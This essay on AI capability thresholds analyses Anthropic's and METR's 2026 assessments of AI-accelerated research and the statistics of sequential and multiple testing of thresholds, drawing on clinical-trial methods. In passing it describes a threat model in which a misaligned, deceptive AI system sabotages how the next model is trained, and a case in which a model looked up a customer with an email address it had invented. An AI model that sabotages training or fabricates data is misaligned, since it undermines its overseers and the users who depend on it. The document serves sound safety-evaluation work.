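Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of July 15. The company concluded that it had not met the AI research threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), and the company's task-based evaluations were saturating. That left estimates of the pace of research as the main evidence. In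 the public report, Anthropic estimated that research had sped up by less than a factor of 2.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

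An estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold but does not rule out that Anthropic had crossed it. To reject "at least 2" at the 0.05 level, Anthropic would have needed a standard error of less than 1%, and nobody can measure research progress that precisely. In its November review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not. Both opinions are compatible with a test that neither shows nor excludes a crossing.

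METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as that review. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that METR wrote that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

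Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI. Scores on the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This evidence is not enough to show by a formal test that the rate doubled, or to rule it out.

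The choice of baseline adds more uncertainty. Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The policy also uses the fastest earlier progress as a baseline. If that progress was 10% faster than the baseline METR used, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7.

METR was more confident about some of the causes. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and its subjective estimate was that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. But the threshold requires only that automation be a plausible cause, so this condition was easier to meet than the doubling.

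Some observers thought the evidence was already sufficient. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She also estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled overall progress:

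1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labor. If the two are about equally important, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is about 10 times.

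In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about 12 times, although METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate depends heavily on her assumptions, especially that labor and computing power are equally important. If her estimate is roughly right, AI can make researchers' work many times faster while the company still needs them.

Anthropic's official position changed within three weeks. Zinner compares the three versions of its prospectus for selling shares to the public. In the first, filed on October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

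On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The model did not seem close to being able to replace all the company's researchers. A day later, in the third version of the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

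Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Outsiders therefore cannot check the forecasts behind Anthropic's conclusion.

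### Thresholds for models and thresholds for companies

The statements of November 9 and 10 are consistent because the first is about what one model can do and the second is about how fast the company expects to make progress.

These two claims are nested. If a model meets the AI research threshold, the company that built it does too, but a company can also meet the threshold through the combined effect of several models or through the progress it expects. The null hypothesis that the company has not met the threshold therefore implies that this model has not met it.

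A rule-in sequence would test the company first, and a rule-out sequence would test the model first. Anthropic's November statements look like the results of a rule-out sequence. Anthropic tentatively ruled out that Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, but it could not rule this out for the company as a whole and declared that the company had met it. This resembles its earlier decision on Claude Opus 4, when it ruled out the higher safety level but not the lower one.

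To test a company-level threshold, evaluators need a trend across several models, including unreleased ones, and cannot get it by running one model on more tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. Data on unreleased models made this explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

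More tasks would reduce the uncertainty in each model's score but would not increase the number of models. The policy's minimum of three model generations for a baseline is a small sample for estimating a trend. The trend also depends on the date assigned to each model. METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, because models can start speeding up research well before their public release.

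Most of the safeguards that Anthropic plans at this threshold apply to the whole company and would be hard to limit to a single model. They include keeping logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search those logs for security threats, and running ambitious security research projects.

Other parts of the policy still refer to individual models. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the AI research threshold. The company must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. On November 10, Anthropic had met the threshold but had not named a model that crossed it. The definition does not make clear whether the review requirement applies in that case, although Anthropic separately plans to get outside review once it reaches the threshold. Its commitment to delay development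 if it has a clear lead over competitors handles this case better, because it includes highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

A third kind of threshold depends on how people use a model. Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" applies to systems that are moderately capable of acting autonomously and deceptively, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and are heavily relied on. Such a system could carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how a company trains the next model. A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if a company gave it more access, while a stronger model would remain below it if nobody used it for sensitive work.

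For this threshold, evaluators can't rank models by ability and assume that every model above a certain point has crossed it. They could test ability and access separately, and count the threshold as crossed only if both conditions hold. A company can mostly settle the access condition from its records, by checking which systems a model is connected to and how much its staff rely on it. If that condition clearly holds, evaluators can use the whole error budget for the ability test. The result remains valid only until the company gives the model new access.

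### Informal gates

Anthropic's current policy does not set an error rate, an order of tests or a correction for multiple testing. In 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced evaluations specified in advance with a general requirement to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This flexibility lets evaluators use better evidence, but it also means nobody can calculate the error rate of the process.

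Companies do use informal gates, where one result determines whether they investigate further. The clearest example is Anthropic's "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities, also introduced in version 2.0. It replaced an earlier threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching the checkpoint led only to more evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. The earlier threshold would have triggered those safeguards automatically, but Anthropic no longer thought the ability by itself required them. OpenAI's preset scores on automated evaluations have a similar role.

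A gate of this kind cannot increase false alarms. If evaluators declare a threshold crossed only after a model passes both the gate and a valid rule-in test, a false declaration still requires a false positive on the rule-in test. However, a model past the threshold may fail the gate and not be examined further.

Suppose evaluators investigate further only if a model completes at least 15 of the 20 gate tasks. If a dangerous model has a 95% chance of completing each task, they will miss it only 0.03% of the time. If its chance is 70%, perhaps because the gate tests a somewhat different ability, they will miss it 58% of the time.

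Lowering the passing score to 10 reduces that 58% to 1.7%. A model that succeeds on only 30% of the tasks would then trigger a needless investigation about 5% of the time, and a model that succeeds on half of them would do so 59% of the time. An investigation does much less harm than an attack, so evaluators should usually accept many false alarms at the gate and apply a stricter standard afterwards.

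Developers can also guard against missed crossings with a margin. Before version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and a threshold. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic dropped the figure because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise number. In a review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions.

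Other gates compare a new model with an older one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report would cover much of what the policy required at AI R&D-4, without Anthropic deciding whether the model had crossed that threshold. Under a similar rule in the current policy, Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed.

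These comparisons are easier to test than an absolute threshold because both models can attempt the same tasks. But if the reference model keeps changing, a series of small improvements might never count as significant, even if the last model is far stronger than the first. Comparing every new model with the same older one, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, avoids this problem.

Anthropic could also add thresholds that are nested by design. In version 3.4 of its policy, it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. If it set these at 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the baseline rate of progress, one estimate with a lower confidence bound could test all three, each at the full alpha.

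METR's main interval of 1.5 to 2.8 lies entirely above 1.25 but includes 2, so Anthropic could have declared the 1.25 threshold crossed while the evidence for a doubling remained inconclusive. That declaration would have been doubtful under the assumptions that put the estimate at only 1.1, so Anthropic would have needed to choose its measure of progress in advance.

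## Whether AI abilities arrive in order

Few of the thresholds in real policies are nested by definition, but models might still reach them in order. If every model that passed a harder test has also passed the easier one, evaluators may take the order for granted. Psychologists have methods for checking such claims about people, and evaluators can use the same methods on models.

### Guttman scales

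A set of tests forms a Guttman scale if everyone who passes a harder test also passes all the easier ones. Louis Guttman set out the idea in 1944. In school arithmetic, for example, a pupil who can do long division can usually add and multiply too. On a perfect scale, you can work out which tests someone passed from how many they passed. Four tests can produce 16 patterns of passes and failures, but only five fit a Guttman scale.

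The thresholds on the invented ladder are nested because each is a point on one scale, the model's time horizon. If evaluators instead defined each level separately, as success on more than half of the tasks of that length, a model could reach the 24-hour level without reaching the 8-hour one. The table shows invented results for six models.

| Model | 8 hours | 24 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours | Results that break the order |
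|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| D | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| F | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |

The last column gives each model's errors, meaning the smallest number of its results that would have to change for it to fit the scale. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is one minus the total number of errors divided by the total number of results. Here it is 1 − 2/24, or 0.92, and researchers usually accept a scale at 0.90 or more.

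The coefficient can be high just because nearly everyone passes the easy tests and fails the hard ones. Guessing the most common result at each level would get 17 of the 24 results right and seven wrong. The scale gets only two wrong, so it removes 71% of the errors. This figure is the coefficient of scalability, and the usual minimum is 60%.

By both standards the six models form a good scale. Yet model F passed more difficult tests than any other, and evaluators who started its fixed sequence at 8 hours would have stopped there and declared nothing. The coefficients describe all six models together, so they can indicate a good scale even when the one model a safety decision concerns is an exception.

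Model F might also have been unlucky. A model that succeeds on 85% of tasks would fail the 20-task test, which requires 15 successes to pass, 7% of the time. Guttman's method treats such a failure the same as a real gap in ability. Evaluators would have to give model F new 8-hour tasks to tell the two apart.

### Mokken scales

The political scientist Rob Mokken proposed a probabilistic version in 1971. On a Mokken scale, a more able person has a higher chance of passing each test, but may still fail an easy one. The tests have a single order only if, for any two of them, the same one is easier at every level of ability.

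Mokken's method looks at the tests two at a time and counts how often someone passes the harder one and fails the easier one. It then compares that count with the number expected if the results were unrelated. For instance, one of the six models failed at 8 hours and four passed at 24. If those results were unrelated, the expected number of models that did both would be 6 × 1/6 × 4/6, or 0.67. Over all six pairs of levels, the expected number of violations is 3.17. The coefficient is

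H = 1 − observed violations / expected violations.

A perfect scale has an H of 1, and unrelated tests have an H of about 0. Researchers usually require at least 0.3 and call a scale strong at 0.5 or above.

The table has four violations, one from model D and three from model F, which failed at 8 hours but passed at three harder levels. H is therefore 1 − 4/3.17, or −0.26, so the levels do not form a scale. If model F had passed at 8 hours, H would have been 0.45, which indicates a fairly good scale. Because one result out of 24 can change the conclusion this much, evaluators would need far more than six models.

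They would also need models that are reasonably independent. Many models are versions of one another, trained on similar data, and will share gaps. A long record of models reaching the levels in order may be only weak evidence that the first model trained in a new way will do the same.

### Easy failures and hard successes

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence on language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They gave 32 models questions in five areas: addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting text. For each question, they estimated the chance that an average person would fail it.

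Models were less accurate on questions that are harder for people, so their abilities followed a rough order. But they made errors on even the easiest questions. Models that could add 50-digit numbers might still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest ones. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

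These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out systems that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. The best recent evidence on difficulty comes from METR's software tasks, which have the same kind of scale as the invented ladder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 of these tasks. METR's usual method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs, but Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data.

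They found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well over the whole range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Levels at 4 and 15 minutes would therefore have no dependable order, while levels at 30 minutes and 5 hours would be much further apart in difficulty.

A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR ran each model several times on each task. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of these sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A model with a 50% success rate at some length therefore tends to solve some of the tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time. Evaluators who run the same tasks again learn little about which other tasks the model can do.

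### One ability or several

Real thresholds often concern different kinds of work, so evaluators also need to know whether a model that is strong in one area is strong in the others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two effort settings as two configurations. The study used 12 benchmarks, including four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. The main analysis covered the 96 configurations with scores on all 12.

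Scores on any two benchmarks rose together, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain these correlations. Using a rule he had chosen in advance, he found only one. When he extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate ability.

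Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees. The benchmarks therefore seem to measure a little more than one ability, but nothing specific to economic work.

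A strong general ability is not enough to put thresholds in order, because better models only tend to be better at everything, and an order requires exceptions to be rare. Predictions from the simple average were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. If those errors are roughly normal, a model predicted to be half a standard deviation above a threshold has about a 15% chance of being below it.

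Part of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the size of the drop is very uncertain. Evaluators deciding about a new model want to compare its abilities with those of other current models, and the pattern may be weaker among current models.

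Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on work that a computer can check, but did worse on work that called for judgment. When they had to design new AI evaluations, for example, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could not assume that a model that had passed a threshold for long coding tasks had also passed one for research judgment, even if the judgment tasks take people less time.

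The gap is wider in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual puzzles, many of which involve careful counting. Three people solved 96.1% of them on average, taking about 34 seconds per puzzle. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved nine, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved three, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding.

The six models also differed in which puzzles they solved. Each solved at least one, and on a perfect Guttman scale the other five would have solved any puzzle that the weakest model did, but no puzzle was solved by all six. With so few successes, luck may explain some of this. Such unevenness is usually called "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses the word and warns that this unevenness makes AI hard to assess with a single metric.

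### When one skill depends on another

The case for an order is strongest when a harder task requires an easier skill. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) propose such an order for AI agents in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop and sorted the failures into five levels: using tools, planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping to the facts, and common sense. Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels, and stronger models mostly at the last two.

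The design may make the levels look more orderly than they are. A model that can't search the customer database never gets far enough to show whether it has common sense, so the study counts its failure as a tool-use failure. Weak models could have gaps at every level, and the study would record mainly the lowest. Ritchie and colleagues also describe the hierarchy as a way of diagnosing problems, not a strict sequence. Even leading models sometimes made mistakes in basic tool use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once looked up a customer with an email address it had made up.

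A model may also learn a harder skill without fully learning the simpler one beneath it. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), researchers trained networks on a task that depends on a simpler skill. The networks learned the part of the simpler skill that the task needed, while the rest became harder to detect inside them. Their predictions were almost perfect on ordinary inputs, with an average error less than a thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set, but their probabilities were off by up to about 25 percentage points on specially constructed inputs. The gaps in the simpler skill explained only some of these failures.

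The researchers chose this artificial task because they knew exactly which simpler skill it required. For a threshold such as helping with a weapon, nobody has a complete list of the skills involved. Success at the harder task is good evidence that a model has the parts of the simpler skill that the task requires, but weaker evidence that it has the other abilities the lower threshold covers.

### Using the order only to schedule tests

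The harm from assuming a false order depends on how evaluators use that order. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of the tasks at a lower level, just short of that level's threshold, and on 85% at a higher level. Evaluators give it the 20-task test at each level.

If evaluators use the order only to decide which test comes first, the familywise error rate stays below 5%, because the proof for fixed sequences holds for any order. The uneven model passes the lower test by luck 2.1% of the time, and otherwise the sequence stops before the higher test. Evaluators therefore detect that the model has crossed the higher threshold in only about 2% of cases, even though it would pass the higher test 93% of the time.

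The loss is hard to notice in averages. Suppose one in 20 of the models past the higher threshold is uneven in this way, and the others always pass the lower test. The sequence would then detect 89% of the higher crossings, compared with 93% if evaluators tested the higher level alone. Nearly all of the difference comes from the uneven models, so a developer that checked its procedure against typical models would miss it.

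### Inferring a lower crossing from a higher one

Evaluators might skip the lower test and declare both thresholds crossed whenever a model passes the higher one. This does not raise the familywise error rate if the thresholds are nested, but otherwise evaluators are declaring the lower threshold crossed without having tested it.

For the uneven model, evaluators would correctly declare the higher threshold crossed 93% of the time, and each time they would falsely declare the lower one crossed too. The familywise error rate is therefore 93%. Adding tasks would bring it closer to 100%, because evaluators would be more likely to detect that the model had crossed the higher threshold.

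A false declaration of this kind leads a developer to apply some unnecessary safeguards. The reverse inference, which version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy relied on, is more dangerous because a developer using it would clear the uneven model without testing its strongest ability.

A good record can make the inference more reasonable, but establishing one takes many models. Suppose 30 models have passed the higher test and all of them had crossed the lower threshold. Even if they were a random sample of all models that pass the higher test, the 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions would be 9.5%. Evaluators who rely on the record should report the lower crossing as an inference, include that bound, and list it separately from the declarations that their tests support.

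### Pooling results across levels

Errors caused by this assumption are hardest to notice when it is built into the test itself, as in one of the dose-finding methods that Hsu and Berger criticised. *Finding Minimum Effective Dose With Multiple Testing Procedures* (Opoku Asantewaa and Kerns, 2016) describes other procedures that assume the effect never falls as the dose rises.

That assumption lets researchers use more of their data. If a high dose is no better than the placebo, and the effect never falls with the dose, then a lower dose must be equal to the placebo. Researchers can therefore combine the low-dose and placebo groups and compare the high dose with both. With 25 patients in each group, this gives the same precision as comparing the high dose with the placebo alone using about 33 patients in each group.

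In 1997, the statistician Peter Bauer showed that some procedures of this type can far exceed their stated error rate when the assumption is false. Suppose the high dose does nothing, and the low dose makes patients worse by one standard deviation. The combined low-dose and placebo group then averages half a standard deviation below the placebo group alone. The high dose looks better than this combined group, so it passes a test of effectiveness at the 5% level 65% of the time. Comparing the high dose directly with the placebo would keep the error rate at 5%.

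AI evaluators could make the same mistake with tasks of different lengths. If success falls as tasks get longer, a model that succeeds on at most half of the tasks at the lower level also succeeds on at most half at the higher level. Evaluators can then combine the 20 tasks from each level and declare the lower threshold crossed if the model completes at least 26 of the 40. When the assumption holds, this test is valid and has an error rate of 4%. It also has more power than a test of the lower tasks alone, since a model that succeeds on 80% of the lower tasks and 70% of the higher ones passes about 95% of the time instead of 80%.

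The uneven model passes the combined test 71% of the time because its successes at the higher level offset its failures at the lower one. Each success is real, so an audit of the individual results would find no errors.

A time horizon also pools results, since it comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals allowed for random variation in the data but not for a curve of the wrong shape. The different curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so this flaw hardly affects estimates for current models.

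### Testing the higher level anyway

The simplest protection is to reserve a share of alpha for the higher level and test it whether or not the lower test succeeds, as in the fallback procedure. With two levels and 20 tasks each, this does not reduce power, because a test at 0.025 requires 15 successes, the same as a test at 0.05. Evaluators who give each level 0.025 therefore detect the uneven model's higher crossing 93% of the time instead of 2%, and the chance of any false declaration is still below 5%.

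Larger suites lose that advantage. Suppose evaluators keep 0.04 for the lower level and reserve 0.01 for the higher one. For 80% power against a model that succeeds on 70% of the tasks, they need 40 tasks at the lower level instead of 37, and 60 at the higher level to have the same power after a failed lower test. They also have to run the higher test on every model, even weak ones that a fixed sequence would have stopped early. The higher tasks are usually the most expensive.

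The reserved share does not determine what evaluators should conclude when only the higher test succeeds. They can declare the higher threshold crossed and leave the lower one undecided. If safeguards at the higher level include those at the lower one, the developer can act without first deciding whether the lower threshold has been crossed.

### Defining the levels on one scale

The other option is to turn the levels back into points on one measured scale, such as time horizons of 8 and 24 hours. The thresholds are then nested by definition, and evaluators can test all of them against a single estimate, each at the full alpha. But the results depend on how well evaluators can measure the scale.

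Estimates are least precise at the highest thresholds, where precision matters most. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, but only to 31 (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the invented ladder, that interval would rule out the 80- and 160-hour thresholds but leave the 8- and 24-hour thresholds undecided.

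The interval also omits some errors in the human times. METR's analysis treats the time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few people's attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error would be more serious. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than the typical professional, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean 12 or 62. The growth rate would barely change, because the same factor applies to old and new models, but the error could change whether a model reaches a fixed threshold.

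Nguyen and Fithian analysed tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer ones must follow the same curve. They also cite earlier work in which human time poorly predicted AI success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economic tasks. Instead of human time, evaluators could use a general ability score estimated from all the results. Nguyen and Fithian found that such scores, suitably rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons. But a developer cannot work out what a model can do from a score without units, so someone would still have to decide which safeguards each score requires.

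A horizon describes success across many tasks, so even a perfectly measured horizon below 8 hours doesn't rule out that a model can complete one particular 160-hour task nearly every time. If that task is an attack on a power grid, the developer needs a separate test for it, with its own share of alpha.

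## Repeating the tests at every model release

The proof for fixed sequences covers one pass through the ladder for one model. In practice, evaluators repeat their tests, either by checking the same model's results several times as they run more tasks or by starting the ladder again for each new model. Repeated checks on one model test the same null hypotheses and share much of their data. A new model has its own null hypotheses, which may be true even if the corresponding ones were false for its predecessor.

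### Looking again at the same model

Suppose evaluators test the 8-hour threshold at 0.05 halfway through their tasks and, if they fail to reject the null, test it at 0.05 again at the end. For a model exactly at the threshold, the chance of a false declaration is about 8%. If the evaluators instead double the number of tasks only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, the chance is still about 6%.

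Clinical trials usually handle this problem with error spending, which *Interim Analysis*, by DeMets and Lan, describes as a way to control the error rate while keeping the number and timing of the looks flexible. Before the trial, researchers choose a function that sets how much of alpha they may have used by each stage of data collection. It starts at zero and reaches the full alpha when the data are complete. The table shows two common rules for a trial with one look halfway through and one at the end, with a total alpha of 0.05.

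| Rule | Cutoff halfway | Alpha spent halfway | Cutoff at the end | Alpha spent at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.047 | 0.041 |

The alpha spent at the end is the chance that the first false declaration comes at the end. It is smaller than the final cutoff because some results that pass at the end would also have passed halfway. Pocock's rule makes an early declaration easier, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule leaves most of the alpha for the test on the full data.

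### The trap at the second threshold

Error spending fixes the problem for one threshold. It does not control the overall error rate if evaluators use it only for the first threshold on the ladder and then test the second once, at the full 0.05, as soon as the first test succeeds. Hung (2006) showed this in *Considerations in Enhancing Flexibility of Clinical Trial Design in Drug Development* and published the result with Wang and O'Neill in 2007.

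Hung, a statistician at the FDA, simulated trials with two endpoints and one interim look at the halfway point. The simulations used an O'Brien–Fleming rule for the first endpoint and tested the second at most once, only after the first had succeeded. The error rate for the second endpoint reached 4.09%, against a target of 2.5%. This rate depended on the correlation between the endpoints and the size of the drug's effect on the first. It did not exceed the target when the endpoints were independent.

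For example, suppose the ladder has an extra threshold at 18 hours, just before the one at 24, and evaluators test both with a single estimate of the model's time horizon. The estimate's standard error is 0.4 on the log scale halfway through the tasks and 0.28 at the end. The model's true horizon is just under 24 hours.

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the model passes the 18-hour test halfway through the tasks if the estimate is at least 46.5 hours. Passing the 24-hour test at 0.05 takes almost the same estimate, 46.3 hours. So a halfway estimate high enough to produce a false declaration at 24 hours nearly always opens the gate too. If the estimate is below 46.5 hours, the gate stays shut, and the evaluators run the remaining tasks before they test the 24-hour threshold. Although they test that threshold only once, they do so early when the halfway results are misleadingly good and otherwise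 wait for the full results. The chance of a false declaration at 24 hours is therefore almost 8%, as if they had tested it at both looks.

Glimm, Maurer and Bretz (2009), in *Hierarchical testing of multiple endpoints in group‐sequential trials*, derived the exact upper limit for two looks. The limit is 8.0% when alpha is 0.05 and the first look is halfway through. It does not depend on the error-spending rule for the first endpoint, although that rule affects which effect size produces the worst case.

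The original proof for fixed sequences doesn't cover this design because the evaluators choose when to run the second test after seeing related data, which makes that test invalid on its own. Bartroff and Song prove that researchers can test hypotheses in order as data accumulate, using the full alpha for each, if every test keeps its own error rate within alpha across all the looks at the data when it might be run.

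### Giving each threshold its own schedule

Glimm, Maurer and Bretz's correction follows the same principle. Each endpoint gets its own error-spending rule at the full alpha, so researchers do not have to divide alpha between the endpoints. When the first endpoint succeeds at a given look, they test the second at the cutoff its own rule gives for that look.

With Pocock's rule for the 24-hour threshold, the cutoff is 0.030 at both looks. The evaluators then need an estimate of about 51 hours halfway or 41 hours at the end, instead of 46 and 38. Halving alpha to 0.025 at each look would also be safe, but stricter than necessary. In Hung's simulations, halving alpha gave a maximum error rate of 2.09%, below the target of 2.5%.

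The best rule for the second threshold depends on whether testing continues after the first success. In *Multiple investigations in clinical trials*, Glimm (2013) recommends a rule that spends more alpha early, such as Pocock's, if the trial will stop at that point, because the second endpoint won't be tested again. If the trial will continue, similar rules for both endpoints are usually better.

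Continuing a trial after the first endpoint succeeds can substantially increase its power for the second. Glimm gives the example of a trial of a drug for chronic lung disease, with 542 patients in each group and one interim look. When the endpoints are independent, the power for the second is 63.3% if the trial stops as soon as the first succeeds, and 74.6% if it continues to the end when only the first has succeeded. With a correlation of 0.8, the figures are 76.5% and 79.8%. AI evaluators should likewise keep running their planned tasks after declaring the lowest threshold crossed.

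The two-look limit is not exact for designs with more than two looks, though the correction still controls the error rate. Tamhane, Gou and colleagues extend the analysis to these designs in *A gatekeeping procedure to test a primary and a secondary endpoint*.

Maurer and Bretz combined error spending with graphical procedures in 2013. As Le and colleagues explain, each null has its own schedule of looks and spending rule. When a rejection moves alpha to another null, evaluators recalculate that null's cutoffs as if it had held the larger share from the start. The cutoff at each look must not fall when the share rises. The proof is then similar to the one for an ordinary graph, except that it uses each null's chance of a false rejection over all its looks.

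In the earlier graph, an early-warning threshold, A, passes half of its 0.05 significance level to each of B and C. Suppose all three follow Pocock's rule with two looks, and halfway through the tasks the p-values are 0.01 for A, 0.012 for B and 0.02 for C. A's cutoff is 0.030, so the evaluators declare it crossed. B and C now have 0.025 each, which gives each a cutoff of 0.0147, so the evaluators declare B crossed but not yet C. C then receives B's share, which raises C's cutoff to 0.030, and the evaluators declare it crossed too. The second test of C uses the same p-value as the first, so it does not count as another look.

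Users of Le and colleagues' software must fix the schedule of looks and the amount of data at each one in advance. Evaluators who run extra tasks because a result looks promising are no longer following the plan, and Hung warned that enlarging a trial after an interim look may further inflate the error rate for the second endpoint.

### Whether a gate stays open

If a developer's last model passed the 8-hour test and failed at 24 hours, evaluators could start testing the new model at 24 hours and treat the 8-hour gate as already open. This would require fewer tasks and avoid the risk of the new model failing the 8-hour test. If the two tests use separate tasks and each has 80% power, evaluators have an 80% chance of detecting a new model past 24 hours if they start there, and a 64% chance if they repeat the 8-hour test first.

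The shortcut has a logical basis if the new model is at least as capable as the old one, the threshold has the same wording, and the tasks for the two models are comparable. In that case, if the new model is below 8 hours, the old model must be too. So if the old declaration was correct, the inherited one must also be correct, and inheriting it adds nothing to the familywise error rate.

By contrast, if a rule-out test shows that a new model is below the 80-hour threshold, its weaker predecessors are below it too. A predecessor's result doesn't show that the new model is below the threshold, so every new model needs to be cleared separately.

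The first premise fails when a developer releases a smaller model after a large one. It can also fail for a larger model, since training that improves coding may weaken some other skill. If the new model is below 8 hours, the declaration carried over from the old model is false, however strong the evidence about the old model was. The developer then has unnecessary safeguards, but it can remove them after a successful rule-out test, so it is reasonable to presume that a gate stays open unless evaluators show otherwise.

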